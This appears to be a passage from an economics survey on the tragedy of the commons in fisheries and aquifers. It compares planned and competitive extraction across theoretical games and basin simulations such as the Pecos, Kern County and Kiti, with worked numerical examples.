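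Amir and Nannerup (2000), in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*, solved the fish war for two users without shocks and found that the open-loop equilibrium coincides with the planner's optimum. If the rivals' future catches are fixed amounts, a user who takes an extra fish this year loses that fish and its offspring from their own later catches, and so bears the whole loss, as a sole owner would.

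Under feedback play, each user's catch depends on the current stock, so rivals share the loss when one user depletes it. With ten users each taking 7.6 percent of the current stock, the other nine take 68 percent of any extra fish that one user leaves.

The loss in the first section's aquifer example divides quite differently. Of the $0.66 million feedback loss, only about $0.04 million disappeared when the farms committed to fixed paths. The remaining $0.62 million came from the pumping-cost externality, which commitment does not affect. Later work extends Negri's comparison to feedback rules that are nonlinear in the stock. It confirms that strategic behaviour adds to over-pumping, and that the whole gap between competing users and the planner is negligible if the aquifer's storage capacity is large.

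The strategic externality can also determine whether a resource survives. Amir and Nannerup consider a stock that grows by a constant percentage, which corresponds to *a* = 1. At a discount factor of 0.95, the stock keeps growing under a planner if its natural growth exceeds 5.3 percent a year. With two competing users, natural growth must exceed 10.5 percent, and the same calculation for ten users gives 53 percent. A stock with natural growth of 20 percent a year would therefore keep growing under a planner but shrink toward zero under ten competing users.

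Amir and Nannerup propose using their result in regulation by having a regulator ask all users to submit catch plans for several years and then hold them to those plans. No user could gain by breaking such a plan alone, so monitoring should be easier than with ordinary quotas. Amir and Nannerup expect the result to hold for other utility and growth functions, provided that users affect one another only through the stock. It fails if large catches lower the price of fish. It also depends on predictable growth, since a catch fixed five years ago may be far too large after several bad seasons.

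Provencher and Burt divide the loss into cost, stock and risk externalities. To illustrate the risk externality, suppose an extra unit of stored water adds $11 to a farm's income of $50 in a dry year and $1 to its income of $100 in a wet year, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. The unit earns $6 on average. But with log utility, a dollar is worth twice as much to the farm in the dry year, so the farm values the unit as highly as a certain payment of $7.67. The extra $1.67 arises because the water adds most to income when income is lowest. If a neighbour pumps the unit, the farm loses this $1.67, the risk externality, as well as the $6.

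Provencher and Burt, who later simulated a real basin, also place the long-run stock between the myopic stock and the planned one when users follow feedback strategies. The table in the first section shows the same order, but this order can fail when users also affect one another through water quality.

### Risks that widen or narrow the gap

The shock in the fish war multiplies the stock. Fesselmeyer and Santugini study a different kind of risk, a single event that permanently changes the resource. Their example is a shutdown of the Atlantic's overturning circulation, which would harm fish stocks but which fishing does not cause. Users know the yearly probability of the event and cannot affect it. The event may slow the resource's renewal, by raising the exponent *a*, or lower its quality, by reducing the utility of each catch.

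If slower renewal is the only danger, everyone fishes less beforehand, but the planner cuts the catch by a larger percentage. In an example with ten users, *a* is 0.8 now and has a 10 percent chance each year of rising permanently to 0.9. According to Fesselmeyer and Santugini's formulas, competing users reduce their total catch from 75.9 to 71.3 percent of the stock, a cut of 6 percent. The planner reduces it from 24.0 to 19.9 percent, a cut of 17 percent. The ratio of the competitive catch to the planned one therefore rises from 3.2 to 3.6. As before, this is because the planner counts the higher value of a saved fish for all ten users, while each competitor counts it only for itself.

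A danger to quality has the opposite effect. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that the utility of every catch will halve, users want to fish more before that happens. The planner raises the total catch to 27.3 percent of the stock and the competitors raise theirs to 79.0 percent, so the ratio of the competitors' catch to the planner's falls to 2.9. When both dangers are present, the gap widens if the event would, on balance, make the remaining fish more valuable.

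Fesselmeyer and Santugini measure the gap as a ratio of catches, which is not a measure of welfare, but the value functions in their appendix can be used to calculate the welfare loss. In the example with slower renewal, the increase in catches needed to compensate the users goes from twelvefold to about 26-fold. Some of that difference arises because the weaker resource takes longer to recover from overfishing.

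Antoniadou and colleagues keep the multiplicative shock but replace log utility with a power function, in which a parameter *η* measures how willing users are to shift consumption between years. To keep each user's rule linear in the stock, they have to build the same parameter into the growth function. The shock then affects users' decisions only through the average of *θ*^(1 − 1/*η*). With log utility, *η* is 1, so the exponent is zero and the average is always 1.

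For other values of *η*, riskier growth can make the commons problem worse or better. In an example where growth is 20 percent above or below normal with equal probability, the other parameters match the earlier example. If *η* is 0.5, ten users and the planner all save more as a precaution, and the ratio of competitive to planned catches rises from 1.71 to 1.72. If *η* is 2, they all save less because the added risk makes saving less attractive, and the ratio falls from 2.35 to 2.32. These changes are far smaller than the effect of adding another user.

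### Equilibria without over-extraction

Antoniadou and colleagues prove that there is at most one equilibrium in which all users take the same fixed share of the stock. They do not rule out equilibria in which users follow other extraction rules. *The Tragedy of the Commons?* (Dutta and Sundaram, 1993) shows that some resource games have feedback equilibria without over-extraction.

A small example shows how this can happen. Two users share a fishing ground that holds at most 120 tonnes of fish. Each year the remaining stock grows by 20 percent, up to that limit. Each user's profit equals their catch in tonnes, and the discount factor is 0.95. Suppose each user's rule is to take 10 tonnes if the ground is full and half the stock otherwise.

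Following the rule keeps the fishing ground full and is worth 200 to each user. A user who breaks it can take at most 110 tonnes at once, after which nothing remains, so neither user gains by breaking it. The planner could not do better, so the welfare loss is zero. But the same game has another feedback equilibrium, in which each user takes 60 tonnes at the start and the fishery ends, for a loss of 70 percent.

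In this example the users respond only to the stock, which reflects past behaviour. If they can also see and remember one another's catches, they can make explicit threats. A Caltech working paper, *The Great Fish War: A Cooperative Solution* (1982), applied the theory of repeated games to such threats, and Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, worked out which agreements they can sustain in Levhari and Mirman's game. Users keep to agreed catches until someone violates the agreement, then return permanently to the feedback equilibrium.

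Whether this deters cheating depends on patience. With two users, threats can sustain the planner's catches if

*β* ln(2 − *aβ*) − *β*(1 − *a*) ln 2 ≥ (1 − *β*) ln(1 + *aβ*).

The left side reflects the future loss if cooperation ends, and the right side reflects the immediate gain from cheating. When *a* is 0.8, the condition holds for any discount factor above about 0.52, so the agreement collapses only if users value next year's catch at about half of this year's or less.

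Repeating the calculation for ten users raises the threshold for cooperation only to about 0.54. A cheater gains more in a larger group, but the breakdown that follows is also far worse. This result depends on log utility, on every user seeing every catch, and on the threat being credible. After a violation, all the users would be better off forgiving the cheater than punishing the cheater forever, so Cave also examines agreements that survive when users can renegotiate.

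When growth is random and users see only the stock, they cannot tell a bad year from cheating. In the fishing ground with 120 tonnes, suppose that in some years the fish grow by 10 percent instead of 20, leaving 110 tonnes. The users would find the same stock after a normal year in which one of them had secretly taken about 8 tonnes too many. If they follow their rule strictly, a bad year sets off the race for the last fish even though nobody has cheated. They value the agreement less because they know this will eventually happen. If bad years come more often than about one year in twelve, the agreement is worth less than the 110 tonnes that a cheater can take immediately.

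The users could instead tolerate any stock of at least 110 tonnes. The agreement would then survive bad years, but a user could take a few extra tonnes every year and risk discovery only when growth was poor.

*Cooperative and Non-Cooperative Harvesting in a Stochastic Sequential Fishery* (Laukkanen, 2003) models two fleets that catch the same fish one after the other, with an application to salmon in the northern Baltic. One fleet cannot observe the other's harvest. The fleets cooperate until the stock falls below a trigger level, then fish competitively for a fixed number of years before cooperating again. When neither fleet has cheated, this temporary punishment does less harm than a permanent one, but poor recruitment of young fish still leads to competitive fishing from time to time.

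If wells had meters or boats carried observers, users could tell whether the stock fell because of a rival's extraction or bad luck. In Levhari and Mirman's game, random growth does not affect the condition for cooperation if users can see each other's catches.

### Networks, crowds and rival populations

All the models so far treat the resource as a single pool. *Centralized and Competitive Extraction for Distributed Renewable Resources with Nonlinear Reproduction* (De Feo, Fabbri and colleagues, 2025) models a network of areas between which fish or water can move. Several areas each have a single user who extracts there, and the other areas are reserves. The paper derives exact feedback rules for the planner and for competing users under three growth laws, each paired with a matching utility function.

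In the version with logistic growth, the stock grows at a nearly constant rate when it is small and stops growing at the environment's carrying capacity. The matching utility function is −1/*q*. If the discount rate is 2 percent and the maximum growth rate is 50 percent, the planner keeps the long-run stock at 48 percent of capacity. Ten competing users reduce it to 5 percent, and 25 reduce it to zero.

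De Feo and colleagues compare extraction and stocks, but the welfare loss can also be calculated from their value functions. In the logistic version, catches would have to be (*N* + 1)²/(4*N*) times as large to compensate *N* users for the lack of coordination. This factor doesn't depend on the growth rate or the discount rate. In the log-utility version, a continuous-time counterpart of the fish war, the factor is e<sup>*N*−1</sup>/*N*.

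| Number of users | Fish war, one decision a year (*aβ* = 0.76) | Log utility, continuous decisions | Logistic growth, continuous decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.36 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 3.30 | 10.9 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 12.1 | 810 | 3.03 |

*Factor by which catches would have to rise to compensate users for the lack of a planner.*

The two columns with log utility differ because a user who decides yearly is committed to this year's catch and cannot respond to a rival until next year. When decisions are continuous, rivals can immediately start taking any fish that a user leaves. Each user then extracts the same fraction of the stock as a sole owner would, so total extraction is *N* times too high. For ten users, moving from yearly to continuous decisions raises the factor from 12 to 810 without any change in the biology. Replacing log utility and its growth law with the logistic pair then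 lowers it to 3.

The shape of the network affects none of these factors, and the reserves do not reduce the loss. Both results follow from strong assumptions. One is that crowding depends on the total stock, so an overfished area gains nothing from having more room. Another is that the resource moves quickly. In the logistic example with ten users, each fishing area must receive at least 4.7 percent a year of the stock in every other area. Such a resource is close to a single pool, and the theorem does not apply to an aquifer where water takes decades to move from one farm to the next.

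In *Cooperation, Competition, and Common Pool Resources in Mean Field Games*, Dayanıklı and Laurière (2025) study populations so large that no single fisher affects the stock. They use two models to ask whether a fishery is better protected when all fishers give partial weight to their effect on the whole group, or when some cooperate fully and the rest are entirely selfish.

Their simulations start with the stock at 70 percent of its unfished level and run for four units of time. With purely selfish fishers, the stock falls below 30 percent, which they treat as the level of concern, while full cooperation keeps it near 50 percent. The stock stays above 30 percent when every fisher is 30 percent altruistic, but not when half the fishers are fully cooperative and half are selfish. The selfish fishers increase their effort as the cooperative ones hold back, which offsets part of their restraint.

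Dayanıklı and Laurière prove that each model has exactly one equilibrium when the time horizon is short enough. Randomness affects individual fishing effort but not the growth of the fish. Their simulations track stocks and effort rather than welfare, so they do not yield a deadweight loss. The cooperative benchmark also differs from the usual planner. Because the price of fish falls as the total catch rises, cooperating fishers hold back partly to keep the price high, as a cartel would, even though consumers would prefer a larger catch.

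In Vahmian and Paarporn (2026), *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games*, the competitors are the leaders of populations, such as neighbouring countries. One population has a policy that rewards low consumption when the resource is scarce. The leaders of the others each choose their population's extraction rate, and each leader's payoff is that rate multiplied by the long-run level of the resource.

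Vahmian and Paarporn prove that there is exactly one equilibrium in which all the leaders choose the same extraction rate and the resource survives. They also find infinitely many equilibria in which the resource does not survive. In those, the leaders extract so much that none of them could save the resource by stopping alone, so none has a reason to stop.

The effect of adding more populations depends on the responsible population's policy. If low consumption gives a higher payoff near depletion even when everyone else is also consuming little, the resource settles at a positive level however many leaders compete. In one numerical example this level is about 28 percent of full abundance, and with a weaker reward it is about 9 percent. If the policy does not meet this condition, the resource approaches zero as the number of leaders grows. In both cases each leader's payoff approaches zero,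 so even a resource that survives can be almost worthless to those who exploit it.

Vahmian and Paarporn's model has no planner, but the gain from coordination is easy to calculate in one special case. If the policy is too weak to protect the resource against many leaders, and the resource level falls linearly as total extraction rises, *M* leaders who chose their rates jointly could earn (*M* + 1)²/(4*M*) times as much as they do in equilibrium. This is the same factor as in the logistic network model, and it is about 3 for ten leaders.

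## Basin simulations with constant recharge

A basin simulation uses the storage, recharge and crop returns of an actual aquifer, so it estimates the welfare loss in dollars for a particular place, whereas theorists choose the parameters of a solvable game largely for convenience.

Before 1980, most economists expected the welfare loss from uncoordinated pumping to be large. Koundouri (2000), in *Three approaches to measuring natural resource scarcity*, describes two early estimates by Bredehoeft and Young. In 1970 they simulated a hypothetical aquifer and found that management could be worth over $100 an acre, although a higher interest rate or a larger storage capacity would reduce the benefit. In 1972 they estimated a benefit of about $102 an acre, after administrative costs, for a stretch of the South Platte River in Colorado. Gisser and Sánchez (1980), in *Competition versus Optimal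 Control in Groundwater Pumping*, then compared unregulated and planned pumping in the Pecos Basin of New Mexico and found almost no benefit from planning.

### The Pecos Basin

Gisser and Sánchez treated the basin as a single cell, the bathtub of the first section, with constant recharge. They took a straight-line demand curve for irrigation water from an earlier linear-programming study of the basin's farms. Martin (2011), in *Is the gain from a groundwater management policy insignificant?*, lists the parameters, in 1968 dollars and in acre-feet (an acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres):

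- Farms cut their yearly pumping by 3,259 acre-feet for every extra dollar that an acre-foot costs them.
- Raising an acre-foot of water by one foot costs 3.5 cents.
- A one-foot fall in the water table releases 135,000 acre-feet.
- Recharge is 173,000 acre-feet a year, and 27 percent of the water that farms pump returns to the aquifer.

The water table starts at 3,400 feet above sea level, where pumping an acre-foot of water to the surface costs about $6. Gisser and Sánchez compared uncontrolled pumping by myopic farms with optimal control by a planner, discounting the benefits of both at 10 percent.

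| | No control | Optimal control |
|---|---|---|
| Pumping at the start (acre-feet a year) | 450,825 | 448,056 |
| Final pumping (acre-feet a year) | 237,000 | 237,000 |
| Final water level (feet above sea level) | 1,525 | 1,538 |
| Present value | $309,990,007 | $310,002,484 |

The gain from optimal control is $12,477, or about 0.004 percent. Surveys usually report the figure as 0.01 percent. Gisser and Sánchez concluded that the authorities could ignore the common-property problem in such a basin.

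### Why the two paths nearly coincide

Let *b* be the amount by which farms cut their yearly pumping when water becomes a dollar dearer, and *k* the cost of raising one unit of water by one foot. If the water table falls by a foot, water costs *k* more and the farms pump *bk* less. After return flow, the aquifer then loses (1 − *α*)*bk* less each year. Dividing by the storage *As* gives

*m* = (1 − *α*)*bk* / (*As*),

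which is the share of the remaining distance to its final level that the water table covers each year. In the Pecos Basin *m* is 0.000617. The table falls by 1.16 feet in the first year and takes about 1,100 years to get halfway.

Under a planner, the table also covers a fixed share of its remaining distance each year. With a discount rate of *ρ*, that share is

*n* = ½ { √[(*ρ* + 2*m*)² − 4*m*²] − *ρ* }.

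If *m*² is small enough to drop, the square root becomes *ρ* + 2*m*, and *n* equals *m*. Gisser and Sánchez state the condition on *m*² as [*bk*(1 − *α*)/(*As*)]² ≈ 0. The loss vanishes when the slope of demand times the slope of pumping cost is small relative to the aquifer's area times its storativity. For the Pecos Basin, *n* is 0.000613, so the two water tables fall at almost the same speed. Their final levels differ by *R*/(*ρAs*), or 12.8 feet, but after a century they differ by only about 1.5 feet.

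Ample storage keeps the user cost low, as in the first section's larger aquifer. At the start of the Pecos simulation, it is about 85 cents per acre-foot. If farms whose demand is insensitive to price had to pay this cost, they would reduce their pumping by only 2,769 acre-feet, or 0.6 percent.

The welfare loss is even smaller, because the benefit of each excess acre-foot falls short of its full cost by only about 42 cents on average. For 2,769 excess acre-feet, the loss is about $1,200 in the first year, when the farms' net benefit is $31 million. At a 10 percent discount rate, losing $1,200 every year has a present value of $12,000, close to the published figure.

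With linear demand, the yearly net benefit is a triangle whose area grows with the square of the amount pumped. The yearly loss is a similar triangle, with excess pumping in place of total pumping. When *m*/*ρ* is small, excess pumping is roughly the fraction *m*/*ρ* of the total, so the loss is roughly (*m*/*ρ*)² of the net benefit. This is why a 0.6 percent error in pumping causes a 0.004 percent loss in value.

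It also shows that the published condition is incomplete, because *m*² has to be small relative to *ρ*². In the first section's example with ten farms, *m* is 0.02, so *m*² is only 0.0004. But the discount rate is 5 percent, so *ρ*² is only 0.0025, and the farms lose about 7 percent.

The next table applies the same model to altered versions of the Pecos Basin, keeping recharge and initial pumping as they were.

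| Version of the Pecos Basin | *m*/*ρ* | Loss as a share of the unregulated value |
|---|---|---|
| Original, discount rate of 10 percent | 0.006 | 0.004% |
| Discount rate of 2 percent | 0.031 | 0.09% |
| A tenth of the storage | 0.062 | 0.32% |
| Demand ten times as responsive to price | 0.062 | 0.32% |
| A tenth of the storage and a discount rate of 2 percent | 0.31 | 5.2% |

No single change makes the Pecos loss large. A low discount rate and a small aquifer together raise it more than a thousandfold.

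The model also matches a result for the Texas High Plains, where Nieswiadomy (1985) estimated water demand and found a gain of 0.28 percent at a discount rate of 10 percent. Storage there is almost five times that of the Pecos Basin, but a one-dollar rise in price cuts pumping by 41 times as much. This makes *m* about nine times as large, and the model then gives a loss of 0.28 percent.

### Tests in other basins

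Other economists soon made the comparison elsewhere, often with changes to the model. Koundouri's *Current issues in the economics of groundwater resource management* (2004) reviews this work, including models with uncertain water supplies. The table covers the studies with constant recharge, plus later results for the Kiti aquifer in Cyprus. The gains are percentages of what unregulated users obtain and exclude the cost of management.

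| Basin | Change to the Gisser–Sánchez model | Discount rate | Gain from planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pecos, New Mexico | None | 10% | 0.004% |
| Pecos, New Mexico | Curved demand | 10% | 0.01% |
| Yolo, California | None | 10% | 10% |
| Southern Ogallala, Texas | None | 10% | 0.3% |
| Kern County, California | None | 5% | Up to 10% |
| Texas High Plains | None | 10% | 0.28% |
| Texas High Plains | Farmers change crops as water becomes scarcer | 5% to 2% | 1% to 3.7% |
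| Crow Creek Valley, Montana | Confined aquifer, curved pumping cost, uneven land | 6% | 29% |
| Ogallala, eastern New Mexico | Declining well yields | – | 2.95% |
| Ogallala, eastern New Mexico | Demand grows by 2% a year | – | 16.85% |
| Kiti, Cyprus | Nearly depleted, with desalination available | – | 3.8% |
| Kiti, Cyprus | Nearly depleted, with no substitute supply | – | 409% |

Kern County has about 0.9 million acres of farmland, irrigated with groundwater and an unreliable surface supply. Feinerman and Knapp (1983) varied their assumptions over a wide range, and the gain never exceeded 10 percent. It depended heavily on the demand curve and the interest rate. A larger aquifer or higher storativity reduced it moderately, while the initial pumping lift made little difference. The discount rate was half the one Gisser and Sánchez used, which explains part of the contrast with the Pecos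 Basin.

The Yolo result is harder to explain, because Noel, Gardner and Moore (1980) used a discount rate of 10 percent. They studied conjunctive management, in which a planner allocates surface water along with groundwater. Some of the 10 percent gain may therefore come from better use of rivers and canals, which was not an option for the Pecos planner.

Nieswiadomy found that the gain in Texas did not keep rising as demand became more responsive. This makes sense if the whole demand curve changes, because farms that respond strongly to cost would pump less from the start and cut back further as the water table fell, even without a planner. There would then be less excess pumping to prevent, and each excess acre-foot would waste less money.

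Kim, Moore and Hanchar (1989) gave each crop in the Texas High Plains its own demand for water, so that farmers stop irrigating the least valuable crops first. Their planner moves sorghum to dryland farming twice as fast as unregulated farmers do. The gain from planning is still only 1 percent at a discount rate of 5 percent and 3.7 percent at 2 percent. *Optimal Groundwater Management*, a study of the Ascoy-Sopalmo aquifer in Spain's Segura Basin, also divides demand by crop and reports a minimal loss at normal discount and recharge rates.

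The Crow Creek Valley differs from these places because its aquifer is confined, which means that an impermeable layer above it keeps the water under pressure. Pumping releases the pressure, so the water level in the wells can drop steeply even when the aquifer has lost little volume. Worthington and colleagues (1985) found that the unit cost of pumping there rose more and more steeply as storage declined, which gives a planner who anticipates the increase good reason to slow extraction. Differences in land quality also widened the gap in their simulations. The return to water was nearly linear on uniform land, but where land quality varied, the return to each additional unit of water fell faster as farmers used more.

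In eastern New Mexico, the 16.85 percent gain comes from growing demand. Brill and Burness (1994), in *Planning versus competitive rates of groundwater pumping*, noted that Gisser and Sánchez's finding conflicted with the common belief that many aquifers will run low too soon. They tested the finding on five counties above the Ogallala aquifer. If pumping grows by 2 percent a year, so does the yearly damage from each foot of drawdown, which raises the present value of the damage about as much as lowering the discount rate by two percentage points. Declining well yields had a much smaller effect. They also found that planned and competitive pumping differed widely at low discount rates.

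Simulations of the Kiti aquifer produced both a small gain and the largest one in the table. *Dynamic adaptation to resource scarcity and backstop availability* (Koundouri and Christou, 2006) models it as a coastal aquifer that supplies households and farms. In the model, seawater enters as the fresh water drains away, pumping costs rise without limit as the aquifer nears exhaustion, and the unregulated users are myopic.

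When desalinated water is available at a constant price, the worst that can happen to users who empty the aquifer is that they have to pay that price. The user cost of groundwater can therefore never exceed the difference between the price of desalinated water and the cost of pumping, and planning raises welfare by only 3.8 percent. If there is no substitute, myopic users destroy a supply that recharge could have maintained forever. A planner stops depleting the aquifer in time and pumps a sustainable amount from then on. Planning then raises welfare by 409 percent, so uncoordinated users obtain only about a fifth of the planner's total.

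This figure holds only if the aquifer is close to exhaustion, users do not react to the danger, and no other water is available at any price. Kiti is coastal and can desalinate seawater, so 3.8 percent is probably the more realistic estimate there. The larger figure is more relevant to inland places where farms or towns have no other water source.

### Objections to the model

The Kiti result depends on the aquifer having a bottom, and the Pecos model has none. Saak and Peterson (2006), in *Groundwater Use under Incomplete Information*, point out that Gisser and Sánchez let the pumping lift grow without bound. The stock externality is therefore zero by assumption. Gisser and Sánchez argued that a bottomless aquifer fits naturally with an infinite time horizon.

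The effect of the aquifer's bottom on the result depends on how soon pumping would reach it. In the Pecos simulation, the water table falls by about 112 feet in the first century. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a dollar a hundred years from now is worth less than a hundredth of a cent today. A bottom at that depth would therefore hardly change the result, but one that pumping could reach within twenty years might change it completely.

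Saak and Peterson also object that the model assumes users will dissipate all rents, that is, pump until the last unit brings no net benefit. But the Pecos farms still earn a surplus on their earlier units, which together are worth $310 million. Farms that looked ahead would normally lose less than myopic ones, but Martin's calculations for the Texas High Plains, with seven counties as the users, suggest the difference would be slight. Foresight raises the final water level by less than a foot, while a planner would raise it by about five feet.

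The assumption of linear pumping costs is more likely to hide a loss. In *Is the Gisser and Sanchez model too simple* (2014), Tomini argues that this assumption makes the value of water in the ground decline over time, so adding that value to the extraction cost changes little. In the Pecos model, this value, called the user cost, falls from about 85 cents per acre-foot initially to 45 cents in the long run, while the extraction cost rises from $6 to $72. Each extra foot of depth adds the same amount to the cost of pumping an acre-foot, and fewer acre-feet bear that increase as pumping declines. If each foot added more than the one before, the user cost could rise as the aquifer emptied, as the nonlinear costs in the Crow Creek Valley suggest.

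Tomini also criticises the omission of benefits from water that nobody pumps. Esteban and Albiac, in *Groundwater and Ecosystems Damages*, question the Gisser–Sánchez effect because depletion harms ecosystems. Saak and Peterson's model drops the assumption that water flows instantly between wells.

Gisser and Sánchez also held demand constant. Their model leaves out growing towns, new irrigation technology and rising energy prices. It uses hydrological data from the 1960s, some of which, Koundouri notes, hydrologists have since revised. In 1983 Gisser complained that economists treated the total demand for groundwater as if it were "fixed by some Platonic philosopher-king". The result for growing demand in New Mexico shows that assuming constant demand can matter a good deal, although a basin where irrigated farming is shrinking would have a smaller loss than the model predicts.

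A constant demand curve also implies that nobody new starts pumping. Gisser and Sánchez reasoned that only landowners above the aquifer can drill wells. Martin replies that an aquifer's large capacity usually comes from its large area, which leaves room for more landowners to start irrigating. In Martin's version, farmers enter until irrigation earns no more than rain-fed crops. For the Pecos Basin, Martin sets the income from rain-fed crops at $17,233 a year, which leads to 500 farms and no rent in the final state. The planner's solution has a single farm and a rent of $8.7 million a year, even though the water table is only 13 feet higher.

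Most of this gain comes from moving the other 499 farms out of irrigation and into rain-fed crops, which could earn them $8.6 million a year. The higher water table saves only about $0.1 million a year in pumping costs. The calculation also assumes that one farm could irrigate the whole basin as well as 500 farms do. It compares only the final states, which the Pecos water table would take thousands of years to approach, and Martin acknowledges that a complete analysis would compare present values. Martin's model identifies a real source of loss, since too many farms may pay the fixed costs of irrigation, but it does not show that the Pecos farms pump far too much.

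### How well the result has held up

Despite their criticisms, Saak and Peterson judge that the basic result has held under changes to many parameters and assumptions. Replacing the straight demand curve with a bent one made no difference in the Pecos Basin, and letting farmers switch crops left the gain below 4 percent in Texas. They add that Holland and Moore found somewhat larger benefits in markets with other distortions.

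Allen and Gisser (1984), who tested the curved demand, also argued that a real manager does not know the true demand for water and might set a limit that is worse than none. The Pecos results support this argument when the limit is a quota. Unregulated farms pump 0.6 percent too much at the start. A quota would do more harm than leaving the farms alone if it missed the right volume by more than 0.6 percent in either direction, and no manager could estimate demand that accurately.

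A charge per acre-foot would avoid most of this problem, because the farms would choose their own volumes. A charge set 20 percent too high or too low would still capture about 96 percent of the possible gain. But that possible gain is only $12,477, so reading the meters would probably cost more than it was worth.

*Are We Consuming Too Much Groundwater?* (Greaney, Shapiro and Wagner, 2026) is the broadest test so far, covering many of the world's roughly 3,400 aquifers. It combines satellite measurements of extraction with data on farm output and energy costs. It models each aquifer as a single cell with constant recharge, as Gisser and Sánchez did, but gives the aquifer a known depth and allows users to exhaust it.

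Greaney and colleagues estimate that current extraction costs the world 2.6 percent of the present value of its aquifers, with losses above 10 percent in some aquifers. They attribute the modest average partly to rising pumping costs, which restrain users as the water table falls, and partly to discounting, which reduces the present value of distant losses. They value the world's aquifers at $103 trillion or more, so the total loss amounts to trillions of dollars.

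This estimate assumes that users keep behaving as they do now, and most of them pump less than myopic users would. Greaney and colleagues also simulate complete myopia, to allow a closer comparison with the Pecos study. Complete myopia eventually drains a tenth of the aquifers and makes pumping more than three times as expensive in the long run as under current behaviour. The loss ranges from 3.4 to 12.9 percent of the aquifers' value across their simulations of myopia and of extraction held at today's volume forever. The lowest of these figures is about 850 times the percentage that Gisser and Sánchez found for the Pecos Basin.

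## Basin simulations with random recharge

In simulations of California and Kansas with uncertain rainfall, planning still adds only a few percent to what uncoordinated farms earn, even though the uncertainty gives a planner more to manage. Studies of aquifers in Cyprus and Spain report far larger gains, but uncertainty does not explain the gains in either case.

Some studies treat the rain that refills the aquifer as random, while others do so for the river water, canal water or rain that farms use alongside groundwater. Other models have a single lasting fall in recharge, which users may foresee. A reserve can carry farms through a dry year but cannot make up for a permanent loss of inflow.

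| Basin | What varies | Gain from planning, as a share of what users obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Kern County, California | Surface water | 2.6% |
| Madera County, California | Surface water | 2–3% or 4–5%, depending on the study |
| Northwest Kansas | Rain on the fields | 3.0% |
| Western La Mancha, Spain | One foreseen fall in recharge | 30–36% |
| Kiti, Cyprus | Rain that refills the aquifer | 847% as published, but the cost figures are faulty |

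### Buffer value

Groundwater adds to a farm's total water supply and makes up for shortfalls in surface water. Tsur and Graham-Tomasi (1990) separated these two benefits in *The Buffer Value of Groundwater with Stochastic Surface Water Supplies*. They defined buffer value as the value of a groundwater stock when surface water varies, minus its value if the surface water supply were always at its average.

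The calculation is for wheat growers in Israel's northern Negev, who farm above a fossil aquifer that receives almost no recharge. Rain supplies an average of 3,000 cubic metres per hectare a year, and every amount within a given range of that average is equally likely. Pumping costs the same per cubic metre however much water remains. A single manager decides how much to pump before seeing the year's rain, and discounts the future at 10 percent.

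| Pumping cost ($ per m³) | Stock (billion m³) | Range of rain around the average (m³ per ha) | Value with steady rain ($ per ha) | Value with variable rain ($ per ha) | Buffer value as a share of the latter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | ±500 | 443 | 467 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 20 | ±1,500 | 443 | 715 | 38% |
| 0.05 | 5 | ±1,500 | 437 | 701 | 38% |
| 0.10 | 5 | ±1,500 | 25 | 155 | 84% |

Tripling the range of rainfall raises the buffer value elevenfold, while cutting the stock by three quarters hardly changes it. The buffer value's share is 84 percent in the last row, but the total there is small. At a cost of $0.10 per cubic metre, groundwater is barely worth pumping in an average year, so almost all of its value comes from dry years. In dollars, the buffer value in that row is only half as large as in the row above.

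The manager gains from the buffer even without knowing the year's rainfall in advance. An extra cubic metre of water is worth much more to a parched crop than to a well-watered one, so its average value rises as rainfall becomes more variable. If the manager knew the rainfall beforehand, the Negev buffer value would be at least as large.

Tsur and Graham-Tomasi prove, for a general model with recharge, that the planner's long-run stock is no larger with variable surface water than with steady surface water. A high buffer value therefore does not imply that a planner should hold a larger reserve in the long run. Variability makes water more valuable to use as well as to keep, and a risk-neutral planner uses more of it before the stock reaches its long-run level.

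A high buffer value also does not imply a large loss from competition. Merrill and Guilfoos point out that the Negev study did not compare planned pumping with myopic pumping. Competing farms can also draw on the aquifer when rain fails, so they get a buffer value too. Uncertainty increases the loss from competition only by the difference between the planner's buffer value and theirs.

Suppose the planner would earn 100 from an aquifer with a steady river, and competing farms would earn 97. If a variable river adds 50 to the planner's total and 49 to the farms', the buffer accounts for a third of the planner's new total of 150. But the loss rises only from 3 to 4, and it falls from 3 to 2.7 percent of the planner's total. In the earlier two-period example, the two additions were equal, so the loss did not change.

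In the Negev row with the 84 percent buffer value, each hectare has about 64,500 cubic metres of groundwater beneath it. Farms that ignored the future would pump about 600 cubic metres a year and run out after 107 years. At a discount rate of 10 percent, supply after that date accounts for about 0.002 percent of the present value of an endless supply, so these farms could lose no more than that by failing to plan.

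Competition does unusually little harm in this aquifer because it is large and pumping never becomes more expensive. Competition could destroy more of the buffer in aquifers where users drain the stock before a drought, or where low wells cannot deliver enough water during one. Risk-averse farms would also undervalue the protection that the water they save gives their neighbours (the risk externality).

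### Small gains in California and Kansas

California's Central Valley suits this question because its farms combine unreliable surface water with groundwater. A useful starting point is Dixon's 1989 thesis on Kern County, which estimated the gain from control at 0.3 percent, according to Koundouri's survey. Laukkanen and Koundouri list Dixon's model among those with strategic farms but not among those with random rainfall, so it shows how small the gain can be in that county even without uncertainty.

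Knapp and Olson (1995), in *The Economics of Conjunctive Groundwater Management with Stochastic Surface Supplies*, modeled Kern County's surface water supply as random and found a gain of 2.6 percent from planned pumping over unregulated pumping. With random supplies, the water table keeps moving, but the probability of finding it at any given depth eventually stops changing under both regimes. Knapp and Olson proved conditions under which this happens.

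The planner generally pumps more when the water table is high and less when rivers are full, with some exceptions. The planner can also put surplus river water into the ground, but never does so in the long run. Planning raised average income and made farm returns steadier from year to year.

The 2.6 percent assumes risk neutrality, but steadier returns matter more to risk-averse farmers. In a follow-up in *Dynamic Resource Management*, Knapp and Olson (1996) used a form of utility that separates dislike of risk from unwillingness to shift consumption between years. Risk aversion led the planner to use the same amount of groundwater or less, but the effect was very small. Willingness to shift consumption substantially affected the best extraction rule. These results concern only the planner's choices, so they don't show how much risk-averse farms would lose by competing.

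Koundouri's survey reports gains for Madera County, further north in the valley, of 2–3 percent in Provencher's 1993 model and 4–5 percent in Provencher and Burt's 1994 model. Both models used stochastic dynamic programming. These gains are of the same order as the 2.6 percent loss from current extraction worldwide that Greaney and colleagues estimate using a model with constant recharge.

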